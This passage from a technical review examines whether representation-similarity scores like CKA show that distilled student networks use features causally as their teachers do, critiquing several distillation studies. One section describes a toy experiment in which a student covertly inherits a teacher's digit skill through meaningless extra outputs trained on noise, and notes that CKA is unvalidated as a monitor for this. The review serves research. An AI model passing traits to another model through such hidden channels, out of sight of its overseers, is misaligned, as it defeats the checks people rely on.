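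The formula explains much of this. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and most of them have little influence on any one task. If both components in a pair have almost no influence, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the pair contributes its similarity. Suppose that all 156 pairs have a similarity of 0.95, but in six of them one component has the maximum influence and the other has none. The score would still be $0.95 \times 150/156$, or about 0.91. Dividing by each model's largest drop also removes the absolute size of the effects, so a student whose components all have tiny effects can have the same influence profile as its teacher.

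The similarity term also has weaknesses. For attention heads, Haskins and Adams average the activations over all the prompts and take the cosine between the two averages. If the correct name varies between prompts, averaging removes most of the information about which name is correct. CKA instead subtracts the average and compares the remaining variation. For MLP blocks, Haskins and Adams use only the three leading principal components, which would miss a feature with little variance.

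Haskins and Adams recommend the score mainly for choosing among students that do a task about equally well, and they do not present it as a test of performance. They advise reporting it with the average drop from removing components. DistilGPT-2's failures are outside that use. But even in that use, averaging over all the components would dilute a small, important difference between two students that both answer correctly.

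The scale is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and are not teacher and student, scored 0.765 on number sequences, which makes 0.918 less impressive. Other reasonable ways of matching components and scaling their influence gave GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scores from 0.812 to 0.948 on the digit task. The three teacher and student pairs stayed in the same order under every method, with Llama highest and BERT lowest. Comparisons between pairs are therefore more reliable than any single score, but they are based on only three pairs.

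### Students that inherit their teachers' habits

Other evidence is more favourable to similarity scores. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether image classifiers pick up properties of a teacher that they aren't explicitly trained to copy. They compared each distilled student with an independent student with the same architecture but no teacher.

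In one experiment, a teacher learned to ignore colour changes by training on images with randomly altered colours, while its students saw only images with normal colours. The teacher gave an image and its recoloured copy the same label 92.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for a student trained on the teacher's outputs and 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher. The benefit was considerably smaller when the teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so the student had acquired much of its ability to ignore colour changes from this particular teacher.

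Distilled students also inherited some of their teachers' mistakes. Ojha and colleagues changed images slightly so that the teacher misclassified them. These images fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and students distilled by three different methods 48% to 52% of the time. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled independent and distilled students about equally often. Distillation had therefore passed on some of the teacher's specific weaknesses rather than making the student easier to fool in general.

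Ojha and colleagues then measured CKA at seven points in each network. A student distilled from a teacher of the same architectural family was more similar to the teacher than the independent student was. Matching the teacher's outputs raised CKA more than matching an intermediate layer did, and it transferred colour invariance better. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, distillation hardly changed CKA before the output. They conclude that internal similarity is correlated with inheriting the teacher's properties.

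However, they do not give a correlation coefficient, and the CKA comparison covers only three combinations of network and method. Each score came from 100 images, few enough for the ordinary estimator to inflate it substantially. This matters less when comparing distilled and independent students, because the inflation would affect both. The student with a transformer teacher is a partial exception to the pattern, since it became somewhat less sensitive to colour even though its CKA barely rose.

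Recolouring an image is an intervention, so these tests tell us more about causal behaviour than ordinary accuracy does. But it intervenes on the input, not on a feature inside the network. Recolouring can leave the predictions of two classifiers unchanged even if one encodes colour without using it and the other doesn't encode it at all.

Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance with a linear example. Class labels show only which side of the decision boundary an input lies on, while the teacher's logits also show how far it is from the boundary. If a linear classifier has $m$ input features, a student that matches the teacher's logits on $m+1$ sufficiently independent examples must have exactly the teacher's weights. They also trained a teacher on plain and coloured digits and distilled it using only the plain ones. On the coloured digits, the student's decision boundary was still more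 similar to the teacher's than an independent student's was (0.671 compared with 0.416).

Distillation can transfer the teacher's causal use of a feature, provided that the data separate that feature from other features that correlate with it. In the subject-verb example, the teacher's output is $1\cdot z + 0\cdot c$, where $z$ is the grammatical number of the subject and $c$ is that of the nearest noun. If $z$ and $c$ are equal in every distillation sentence, any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly, including a weight of 0 on $z$ and 1 on $c$, which makes the student rely only on the nearest noun. Adding one kind of sentence in which the nouns differ in number leaves the teacher's weights as the only exact solution.

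### A correlation of 0.98

The strongest numerical support for CKA comes from an unusual form of distillation. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, gave a small network ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights, and they trained it only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still recognized 54.3% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%.

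This hidden channel depends on the two networks starting out alike. To vary the distance between them, Chauhan and Shah set the teacher's initial weights to

$$\theta_T = \theta_S + \lambda\,\delta$$

where $\theta_S$ is the student's initial weights, $\delta$ is a fixed random change and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1.5 in 16 steps. At each step they trained the networks and computed CKA between their second hidden layers on 10,000 digit images. As $\lambda$ rose, both CKA and the student's accuracy fell smoothly, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy was halfway down at a CKA of about 0.85 and reached chance at about 0.70.

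A shared cause could produce this correlation even if CKA does not measure what makes the transfer work. Increasing $\lambda$ pushes the two networks' weights apart, so their hidden layers respond less alike and CKA falls. Their output weights also stop matching, so the student can no longer turn what it has learned from the teacher into correct digit predictions. Almost any quantity that falls steadily with $\lambda$ would correlate strongly with accuracy in this experiment.

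In another experiment, Chauhan and Shah always started the two networks from identical weights but raised the teacher's learning rate, which determines how far its weights move at each training step. The student's accuracy fell by 46 percentage points to about chance, although the teacher still recognized 94.8% of digits. CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the experiment with different starting weights, a score of 0.89 was on the better side of the halfway point. The same CKA score can therefore occur with substantial transfer or none, depending on what made the networks differ.

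One possible reason is that CKA ignores rotation, whereas the student's output weights use particular directions in its second hidden layer. Consistent with this, replacing all the output weights with new random ones cut the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. The test doesn't directly show that similarity remained high, because Chauhan and Shah did not report CKA for it.

Chauhan and Shah also froze one set of weights at a time while the student trained. Freezing the input weights cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output weights cut it only to 38.2%. This is causal evidence about training, because it shows which weights have to change for the transfer to happen. It doesn't show which features the finished student uses to recognize a digit, or whether those features are the teacher's. Chauhan and Shah say they have not validated CKA as a monitoring tool in realistic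 distillation, and that its usefulness beyond this small network is unknown.

### Distilled reasoning models

Language models that reason at length before answering have made distillation more common. Developers often fine-tune an existing language model on text written by a stronger reasoning model. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) examines the features in these students using a crosscoder, which computes one list of features from the activations of two networks and reconstructs each network's activations from that list. A feature that matters for reconstructing only one network's activations may be unique to that network.

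Baek and Tegmark found features related to self-correction and checking calculations, and some directions unique to the distilled models. Altering activations along these directions could make a model overthink or reason more incisively, so the directions have a causal effect on its behaviour.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* compares distilled models with "their base counterparts", the same models before fine-tuning. A later paper, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), also describes it as a comparison of base and reasoning models. Haskins and Adams cite it as evidence about how distillation changes a network, as do Faumi and Sumanathilaka. Haskins and Adams also treat it as a demonstration that a student can reproduce its teacher's predictions by a different mechanism. A comparison with the base model does not support that conclusion, because a direction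 that is new to the student could be a faithful copy of one in the teacher or something the teacher lacks.

Some of what drives a distilled model's behavior may not come from its teacher. Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction in the original Llama model's activations that reliably caused backtracking when they used it to steer the distilled model. Fine-tuning had apparently given an existing direction a new role. To find out whether DeepSeek-R1 backtracks for the same reason, researchers would have to find and change the corresponding feature in DeepSeek-R1.

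## Does training for similarity make the student use the feature as the teacher does?

Distillation on outputs alone lets the student's inner layers develop differently from the teacher's, but a training loss can act on those layers too. Some methods train the student to have activations similar to the teacher's, often measured by CKA. Others change something in both networks, or in their inputs, and train the student to respond as the teacher does. A similarity loss can produce shared causal use only indirectly, while a loss on responses targets it directly but covers only the changes made during training.

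### What a similarity loss leaves open

Because CKA ignores rotation, the loss $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is zero for any rotated copy of the teacher's activations. A rotation of 896 dimensions has 400,960 free parameters, and this loss constrains none of them. But the later weights respond to particular directions, so they produce the teacher's output only if they are matched to the rotation.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) argues that matching the geometry of activations need not transfer what the teacher can do. Han tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers of 896 neurons. The student had the same architecture and kept the teacher's word embeddings, which also serve as the output layer, but every other weight started out random. Han trained it with a CKA loss on every layer, an ordinary distillation loss on the outputs, or both. Perplexity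 measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so a ratio of 1 between the student's perplexity and the teacher's means the student predicts as well as the teacher.

| Training loss | CKA with teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top prediction as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | About 3,000,000 | About 0% |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

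If we ranked these students by CKA, the one that can't predict text at all would come first.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the CKA loss used only the activations at the last token of each text, whereas the output loss and perplexity both cover every token. An output loss restricted to the last token also failed, leaving perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's. In a milder experiment, in which Han randomized 40% of the middle layers, training on CKA alone left perplexity at 742 times the teacher's. So some of the failure may come from training on too few tokens.

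Han also trained a small classifier, which has no token positions and so avoids this problem. After training on CKA alone, the student agreed with its teacher on 50% of inputs, no better than guessing between the two classes. Training on outputs raised agreement to almost 100%. But CKA reached only 0.79, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the score is close to 1.

The language model trained on CKA may also contain more useful information than its outputs reflect. Because its CKA is 0.999, a suitable rotation just before the output layer might restore many of its predictions, as in model stitching. Fitting this rotation would show how much of the failure comes only from mismatched directions.

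In a more realistic experiment, Han distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a separately pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model. Here the activation loss was the squared distance between the teacher's activations and a learned linear map of the student's. Training on this loss alone raised the student's perplexity from 21.15 to over a million in all three runs. Training on outputs alone lowered it slightly, to 20.77, and combining the two losses gave 20.94.

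These experiments test outputs rather than the causal use of a feature. Even a student with perfect outputs may use the grammatical number of the nearest noun, $c$, where the teacher uses that of the subject, $z$. If the layer's activations are the same in both networks and $c = z$ in every training sentence, both losses are zero, so training does not correct this difference.

A CKA loss also penalizes a student only slightly for missing a low-variance feature. The student that encoded the topic but not the subject's number had a CKA of 0.994, so adding the missing feature would reduce its loss by only 0.006.

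### Similarity between heads paired by ablation

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, first posted in September 2025 and since revised) applies the CKA loss only to attention heads that matter for a particular task. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students have 1 or 3 billion.

The main task is entity tracking. The model reads a text that lists which object is in which box and ends with "Box C contains the", and it has to name the right object. Earlier research found the attention heads that do this in Llama models. They include "value fetcher" heads, which attend from the end of the text to the correct object.

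The method has three steps:

1. Remove each relevant head in turn, by replacing its activations with their average, and record how well the network still performs.
2. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect.
3. Train the student on the teacher's answers while raising the CKA of each pair.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{(h,g)}\left(1-\mathrm{CKA}(K_h,K_g)\right)$$

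where $K_h$ and $K_g$ are the Gram matrices of a student head $h$ and its teacher head $g$, computed from their outputs at the last token. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. Training updates only the weights associated with the selected heads, which make up 11% to 15% of the student's attention heads.

The pairing rule is cruder than it sounds. Wadhwa and colleagues measure both effects relative to the student's original performance $P_s$, which then cancels:

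$$\left|(P_s-P_{s\setminus h})-(P_s-P_{t\setminus g})\right| = \left|P_{t\setminus g}-P_{s\setminus h}\right|$$

Here $P_{s\setminus h}$ is the student's performance without head $h$, and $P_{t\setminus g}$ is the teacher's without head $g$. As written, the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two networks performing equally well, even if their performance drops by different amounts. If performance is measured by accuracy, the 1-billion-parameter student starts at 68% and the teacher at 85%. A student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points would therefore match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 19. Two heads can also have equally large effects on performance while serving different functions.

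Even so, training on these pairs made the networks more similar on measures that the loss did not include. The table gives results for the smaller student on new prompts.

| Training | CKA of paired heads | Rank correlation of patching scores | Attention to the correct object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Task loss only | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Task loss and CKA of paired heads | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

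The patching scores, which come from path patching, measure how much the log-probability of the correct object changes when a head's direct contribution to the output is replaced by its contribution on an altered prompt. The researchers then checked whether the heads that mattered most in the student were paired with those that mattered most in the teacher. The attention figures cover only three pairs of value fetcher heads. CKA between student heads and teacher heads they were not paired with stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so training did not simply make all the heads more alike.

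The rank correlation is the best evidence here of a closer causal match, but it rests on only 34 pairs. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.75 with the CKA loss, and from about −0.08 to 0.56 with the task loss alone. The student trained with CKA was also more accurate (77% compared with 73%), and better performance alone might make a student's reliance on its heads more like the teacher's. Path patching also replaced everything that the altered prompt changed in a head's output, so it measures the head's overall importance more than its response to one feature.

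Wadhwa and colleagues ran several controls to test whether the choice of heads mattered. The 3-billion-parameter student started at 72% accuracy on entity tracking.

| Training of the larger student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Task loss only, same heads updated | 77% |
| Task loss and CKA of paired heads | 82% |
| Task loss and CKA of whole layers | 79% |
| Task loss and CKA of randomly paired heads | 63% |
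| CKA of paired heads only | 73% |

Random pairing made the student worse than it was before training. Training with the CKA loss but without the task loss barely improved the student, and it reduced accuracy from 58% to 55% on a second task, about what characters in a story believe. This agrees with Han's finding that similarity alone does not transfer an ability.

The advantage of paired heads over whole layers was statistically significant for both students on entity tracking. For the larger student on the belief task, the accuracies were 65% and 63%, and the difference was not significant. The advantage may come from how CKA weights variance. The output of a value fetcher head at the end of the text probably varies mostly with the object it retrieves, so CKA gives that information a large weight. A whole layer also carries a lot of other information, which may reduce that weight.

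In this experiment, similarity and causal match rose together when the researchers had used interventions to choose the pairs. This does not establish that whole-layer CKA, which distillation studies often report, is related to causal use in the same way. Training on whole layers raised the CKA of the paired heads only from 0.37 to 0.45, and there is no path-patching result for that student. If its rank correlation also rose well above 0.27, a similarity loss would seem useful even without a known circuit, whereas a correlation still near 0.27 would suggest that the benefit depends on the pairing.

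### Training the response to a swap

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, put the intervention itself into the loss. They perform matching interchange interventions in the teacher and the student, each with its own activations, and train the student to give the teacher's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{x_1,x_2}\mathrm{CE}\left(\mathrm{Int}(S,N,x_1,x_2),\ \mathrm{Int}(T,\Pi(N),x_1,x_2)\right)$$

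$\mathrm{Int}(S,N,x_1,x_2)$ is the student's output on the base input $x_2$ when its neurons $N$ are set to the activations they had on the source input $x_1$. The alignment $\Pi$ specifies the corresponding neurons in the teacher, and CE is a cross-entropy between the two networks' predictions. This method trains the student with the alignment fixed, whereas in distributed alignment search the experimenter learns where the feature is in a fixed network. Because the teacher provides the target for every swap, the method works on ordinary text without a causal model of the task.

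This loss can correct a student that reads $c$ even if $z$ and $c$ are equal in every training sentence, because swapping only $z$ makes the teacher and student disagree on half of all random pairs. If we swap $z$ and $c$ together, they always agree and the loss is zero.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues swapped complete activation vectors at 30% of the token positions in a layer. Between sentences with the same layout, such a swap separates the subject's grammatical number from that of the nearest noun only if it covers exactly one of the two words. This happens 42% of the time when the positions are chosen at random. Once a later layer has brought both nouns' numbers to the position before the verb, swapping the complete vector there moves both together.

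Their teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and their students had six or three layers. They tried three alignments. The "middle" alignment pairs one middle layer of each network, the "late" alignment pairs two early student layers with the teacher's last two, and the "full" alignment pairs every student layer with a group of teacher layers. They added the new loss to three standard ones, which train the student to predict hidden words, match the teacher's outputs and match its last-layer activations. The table gives averages over 15 runs for the six-layer student. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests question answering.

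| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | SQuAD, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 70.23% |
| With swaps, middle alignment | 14.32 | 76.71 | 71.93% |
| With swaps, late alignment | 14.93 | 76.80 | 71.47% |
| With swaps, full alignment | 13.59 | 76.67 | 71.96% |

The swaps clearly improved performance, but these scores don't measure whether the student responds to new swaps as the teacher does. Each swap is also, in effect, an extra training example with an answer from the teacher, which alone could improve the scores. The late alignment matches early student layers to the teacher's last layers, yet its GLUE score is as good as those of the other alignments. If the improvement depended on putting each feature in the right place in the student, we would expect the choice of alignment to matter more on GLUE, as it did for perplexity.

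Training on interchange interventions reduces disagreement between the two networks on a sample of swaps, and how well this extends to other swaps must be tested separately. *CAuSE* (2025), a later paper on explaining classifiers in natural language, overstates the result when it describes this training as a guarantee that corresponding interventions have analogous effects in both networks.

### Changing the input

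Researchers can also compare responses without intervening on activations, by changing properties of the input. Cindy Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, base a definition of a mechanism on such changes. Suppose a process $g$ generates each input from a list of properties $u$, such as an object's shape and its background. A model $f$ uses the set of properties $I$ on that input if

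$$f(g(u')) = f(g(u)) \quad\text{for every } u' \text{ with } u'_I = u_I$$

In other words, changing any property outside $I$ doesn't change the output. Any set that contains $I$ also meets this condition, so the smallest such set is the informative one. In the agreement example, that set contains the subject's number for the teacher and the nearest noun's number for the nearest-noun student. Cindy Wu and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the student also gives the teacher's outputs on systematically altered inputs. Their definition concerns a property's effect on the output, not where or how the network computes it.

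To control the available cues, they built images in which up to three things could indicate the class: a photograph, a picture of clothing and the position of a box of random pixels. They trained teachers on each of the seven possible combinations of these cues, distilled the teachers into students using each combination, and tested every student on each combination, which gave 343 settings for each loss. Teachers and students had the same architecture.

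Standard distillation favoured the simplest cue. When the teacher's data and the distillation data both contained the box, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and neglected the photograph. A student could also learn a cue that its teacher had never used, as in the nearest-noun problem. If the box's position and the clothing both indicated the class in the distillation data, a student could learn to use the clothing even when its teacher relied on the box.

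Cindy Wu and colleagues compared standard distillation with two alternatives. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on differences in how sensitive the two networks are to their inputs:

$$\lVert J_s(x)-J_t(x)\rVert^2$$

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each input value. If we treat $z$ and $c$ as inputs in the agreement example, the derivatives are $(1,0)$ for the teacher and $(0,1)$ for the student. The penalty is 2 on every sentence, even if none contains an attractor.

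Contrastive distillation trains the student to be similar to the teacher in the activations just before the output layer. An auxiliary classifier receives one vector from each network and predicts whether they came from the same input, and the student learns to make this prediction easy. If the teacher and student have identical activations at that layer, the classifier can't distinguish them even if one network reads $z$ and the other reads $c$.

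On the images, Jacobian matching had subtle effects. It made students somewhat more likely to acquire cues that only the teacher had seen, and less likely to learn new ones from the distillation data. It reduced the divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs when both had seen the same cues, but increased it when the cues differed.

A second dataset gave clearer results. Its inputs were lists of bits, and the teacher had learned a hard rule, which was to find the relevant group of bits and report whether its sum was odd or even. In the distillation data, a simpler group of bits often gave the same answer. Jacobian matching helped the student learn the hard rule in fewer steps if the simpler group was sometimes wrong, but the student never learned the hard rule if the simpler group was always right.

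So matching derivatives did not solve the problem here, although it does in the agreement example. This may be because derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, whereas the rule depends on flipping whole bits. A confident classifier can have derivatives close to zero at every training input, whichever cue it uses.

Contrastive distillation gave the lowest divergence between teacher and student in every combination that Cindy Wu and colleagues tested. It strongly reduced transfer of the box cue when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, although longer training might reduce this loss. The accuracy loss makes the low divergence hard to interpret, because some of the improvement could come from less confident predictions. A student that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a divergence of at most 2.3 from any teacher, while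 a confidently wrong student can have a much higher one.

In some cases, contrastive training also hindered the student's use of a misleading cue that both datasets contained. This may make the student a better classifier, but it makes the student a less faithful copy if the teacher relied on that cue. Cindy Wu and colleagues warn that the effects of both losses depend on the dataset and the type of input.

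*MCD* (2026) matches the student's responses to the teacher's in vision-language models that learn from examples in a prompt. For each training example that passes a verification step, the method identifies a piece of evidence in the prompt. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's original prediction from that evidence alone, and to change its prediction as the teacher does when the evidence is missing. This targets the causal effect of evidence much more directly than a similarity loss does, but two networks can respond alike to missing evidence and still process the evidence differently.

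### Judging a student by its training score

When a similarity score is part of the training loss, a high score mainly shows that training raised it. Davari and colleagues trained networks to have almost any pattern of CKA scores between their layers, and Cloos and colleagues raised the CKA of random noise to nearly 1. A student trained on CKA is also optimized to raise its score, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score in a student that learned only from outputs.

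The score may not even stay high on other inputs. In one experiment, Han's student had a CKA of 0.998 on text like the training text but only 0.533 on text from another domain. Testing only on new text like the training text would not have revealed this gap. Adding text from the other domain to the training data raised the 0.533 to 0.996.

Even on new inputs, a layer's CKA can't show how the student uses a feature, because it doesn't depend on the weights after that layer. To judge a student trained on CKA, we need a measure that depends on those weights and was not part of the loss. For circuit distillation, the rise in the patching correlation is therefore better evidence of a causal match than the rise in CKA.

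The same caution applies to students trained on interventions. Such a student might learn to respond correctly to swaps through a pathway that is inactive on natural text, where it might still follow the nearest noun. Tests that use the same kind of swap on new sentence pairs might miss this. Sentences with attractors would reveal it, and so might swaps of a different kind or at a layer where no swaps were made in training.
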